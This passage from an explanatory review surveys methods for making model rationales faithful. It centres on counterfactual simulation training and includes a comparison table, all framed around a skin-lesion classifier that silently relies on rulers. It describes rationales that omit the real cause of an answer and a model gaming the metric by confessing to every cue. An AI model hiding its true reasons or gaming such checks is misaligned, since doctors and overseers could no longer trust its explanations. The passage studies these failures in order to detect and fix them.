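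Hase and Potts (2026) also work with text. Their paper, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, targets rationales that omit the cause of the model's answer. The model answers a question with a cue in the prompt and again without it. A simulator then reads the first question, rationale and answer, and predicts the second answer. The rationale counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

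For the skin student, the test would use two versions of the same photograph, one with a ruler, which the student labels "melanoma", and one without, which it labels "harmless". If the rationale mentions only an irregular border, a simulator reading it would predict "melanoma" for both and be wrong about the second. The model would then rewrite its rationale to include the ruler's effect on the label, and training would make the new version more probable and the old one less. The student could still rely on rulers after this training, provided its rationales mentioned them.

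A model could game this by confessing to every cue it sees. Hase and Potts therefore score the simulator with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})},$$

where TPR is the share of influential cues that it detects and FPR is the share of harmless cues that it wrongly flags. A model that always confesses has a TPR and FPR of 1 and scores zero. On a set of questions about logical entailment, training raised the TPR from 12% to 87% and kept the FPR below 3%, for a G-mean of about 0.92.

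The improvement carried over to cues of the same general kind that the models had not seen in training. On these cues, Qwen3-4B, the only model in the study comparable in size to a small VLM, rose from 35% to 61%, and a 235-billion-parameter model rose from the same level to 70%. Accuracy usually fell by a point or two, which Hase and Potts think they could avoid by also rewarding correct answers.

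The method works well when the developer already knows what to vary, but its gains did not carry over to everything. For cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, even after training on such cues. In a separate version, a language model generated varied changes to the question instead of adding a known cue. The simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points, and on some datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better rationales. Training on cues did not help with these general changes either.

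### Which methods would reveal the ruler

| Method | Models tested | What its tests measure | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTT | Text-only student, 3 billion parameters | Whether answers follow rationales | About the same as other distilled students |
| Rationale-enhanced decoding | General-purpose VLMs, 4 to 72 billion | Whether answers follow rationales | Higher than ordinary chain of thought in nearly all tests |
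| Fact | VLMs, 3 and 7 billion | Accuracy and hallucination | Gains of 1.4 to 7.5 points after task-specific training |
| WISE | VLM, 7 billion | Whether stated concepts match expert labels | Gain of 0.7 points |
| ViRL | VLM, 7 billion | Whether zooms hit the reference region | Gain of 2.8 points over rewarding answers alone |
| CoT Gradient | Text-only models and VLMs, 1 to 12 billion, on text tasks | Whether answers depend on the chain, and whether it reveals hints or cheating | None on mathematics without hints |
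| Counterfactual simulation training | Text-only models, 4 to 235 billion | Whether a reader can predict the effect of a cue | Usually a loss of 1 to 2 points |

SCOTT, rationale-enhanced decoding and CoT Gradient all make the answer depend more on the rationale. This secures mediation, which is useful because if the skin student's label depends on the words "irregular border", a doctor who sees that the border is smooth has grounds to reject the label. But that dependence does not explain why the student wrote those words. Of the seven methods, only counterfactual simulation training directly rewards a rationale for naming a cause outside the rationale.

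It has not been tried on a VLM. Only Fact and WISE trained small VLMs on rationales produced by another system, so they are the closest to the distillation described here. Fact does not test faithfulness, and WISE scores its student against the same kind of concept labels it used for training. Nobody appears to have applied one of these methods to a small distilled VLM and then checked its rationales with a faithfulness measure that was not used in training.

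Lv and colleagues note that training a 13-billion-parameter multimodal model for faithfulness can take around 16 high-end GPUs. Hardware is less of an obstacle for small students, and Jiang, Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on four workstation GPUs.

A developer could start with pairs of skin photographs, with and without a digitally added ruler, and rewrite the student's rationale wherever the label changed. The test should then use a cue the student was not trained to acknowledge, such as ink marks on the skin. It should also include a mark that makes "melanoma" less likely, because the text models handled cues against an answer poorly.
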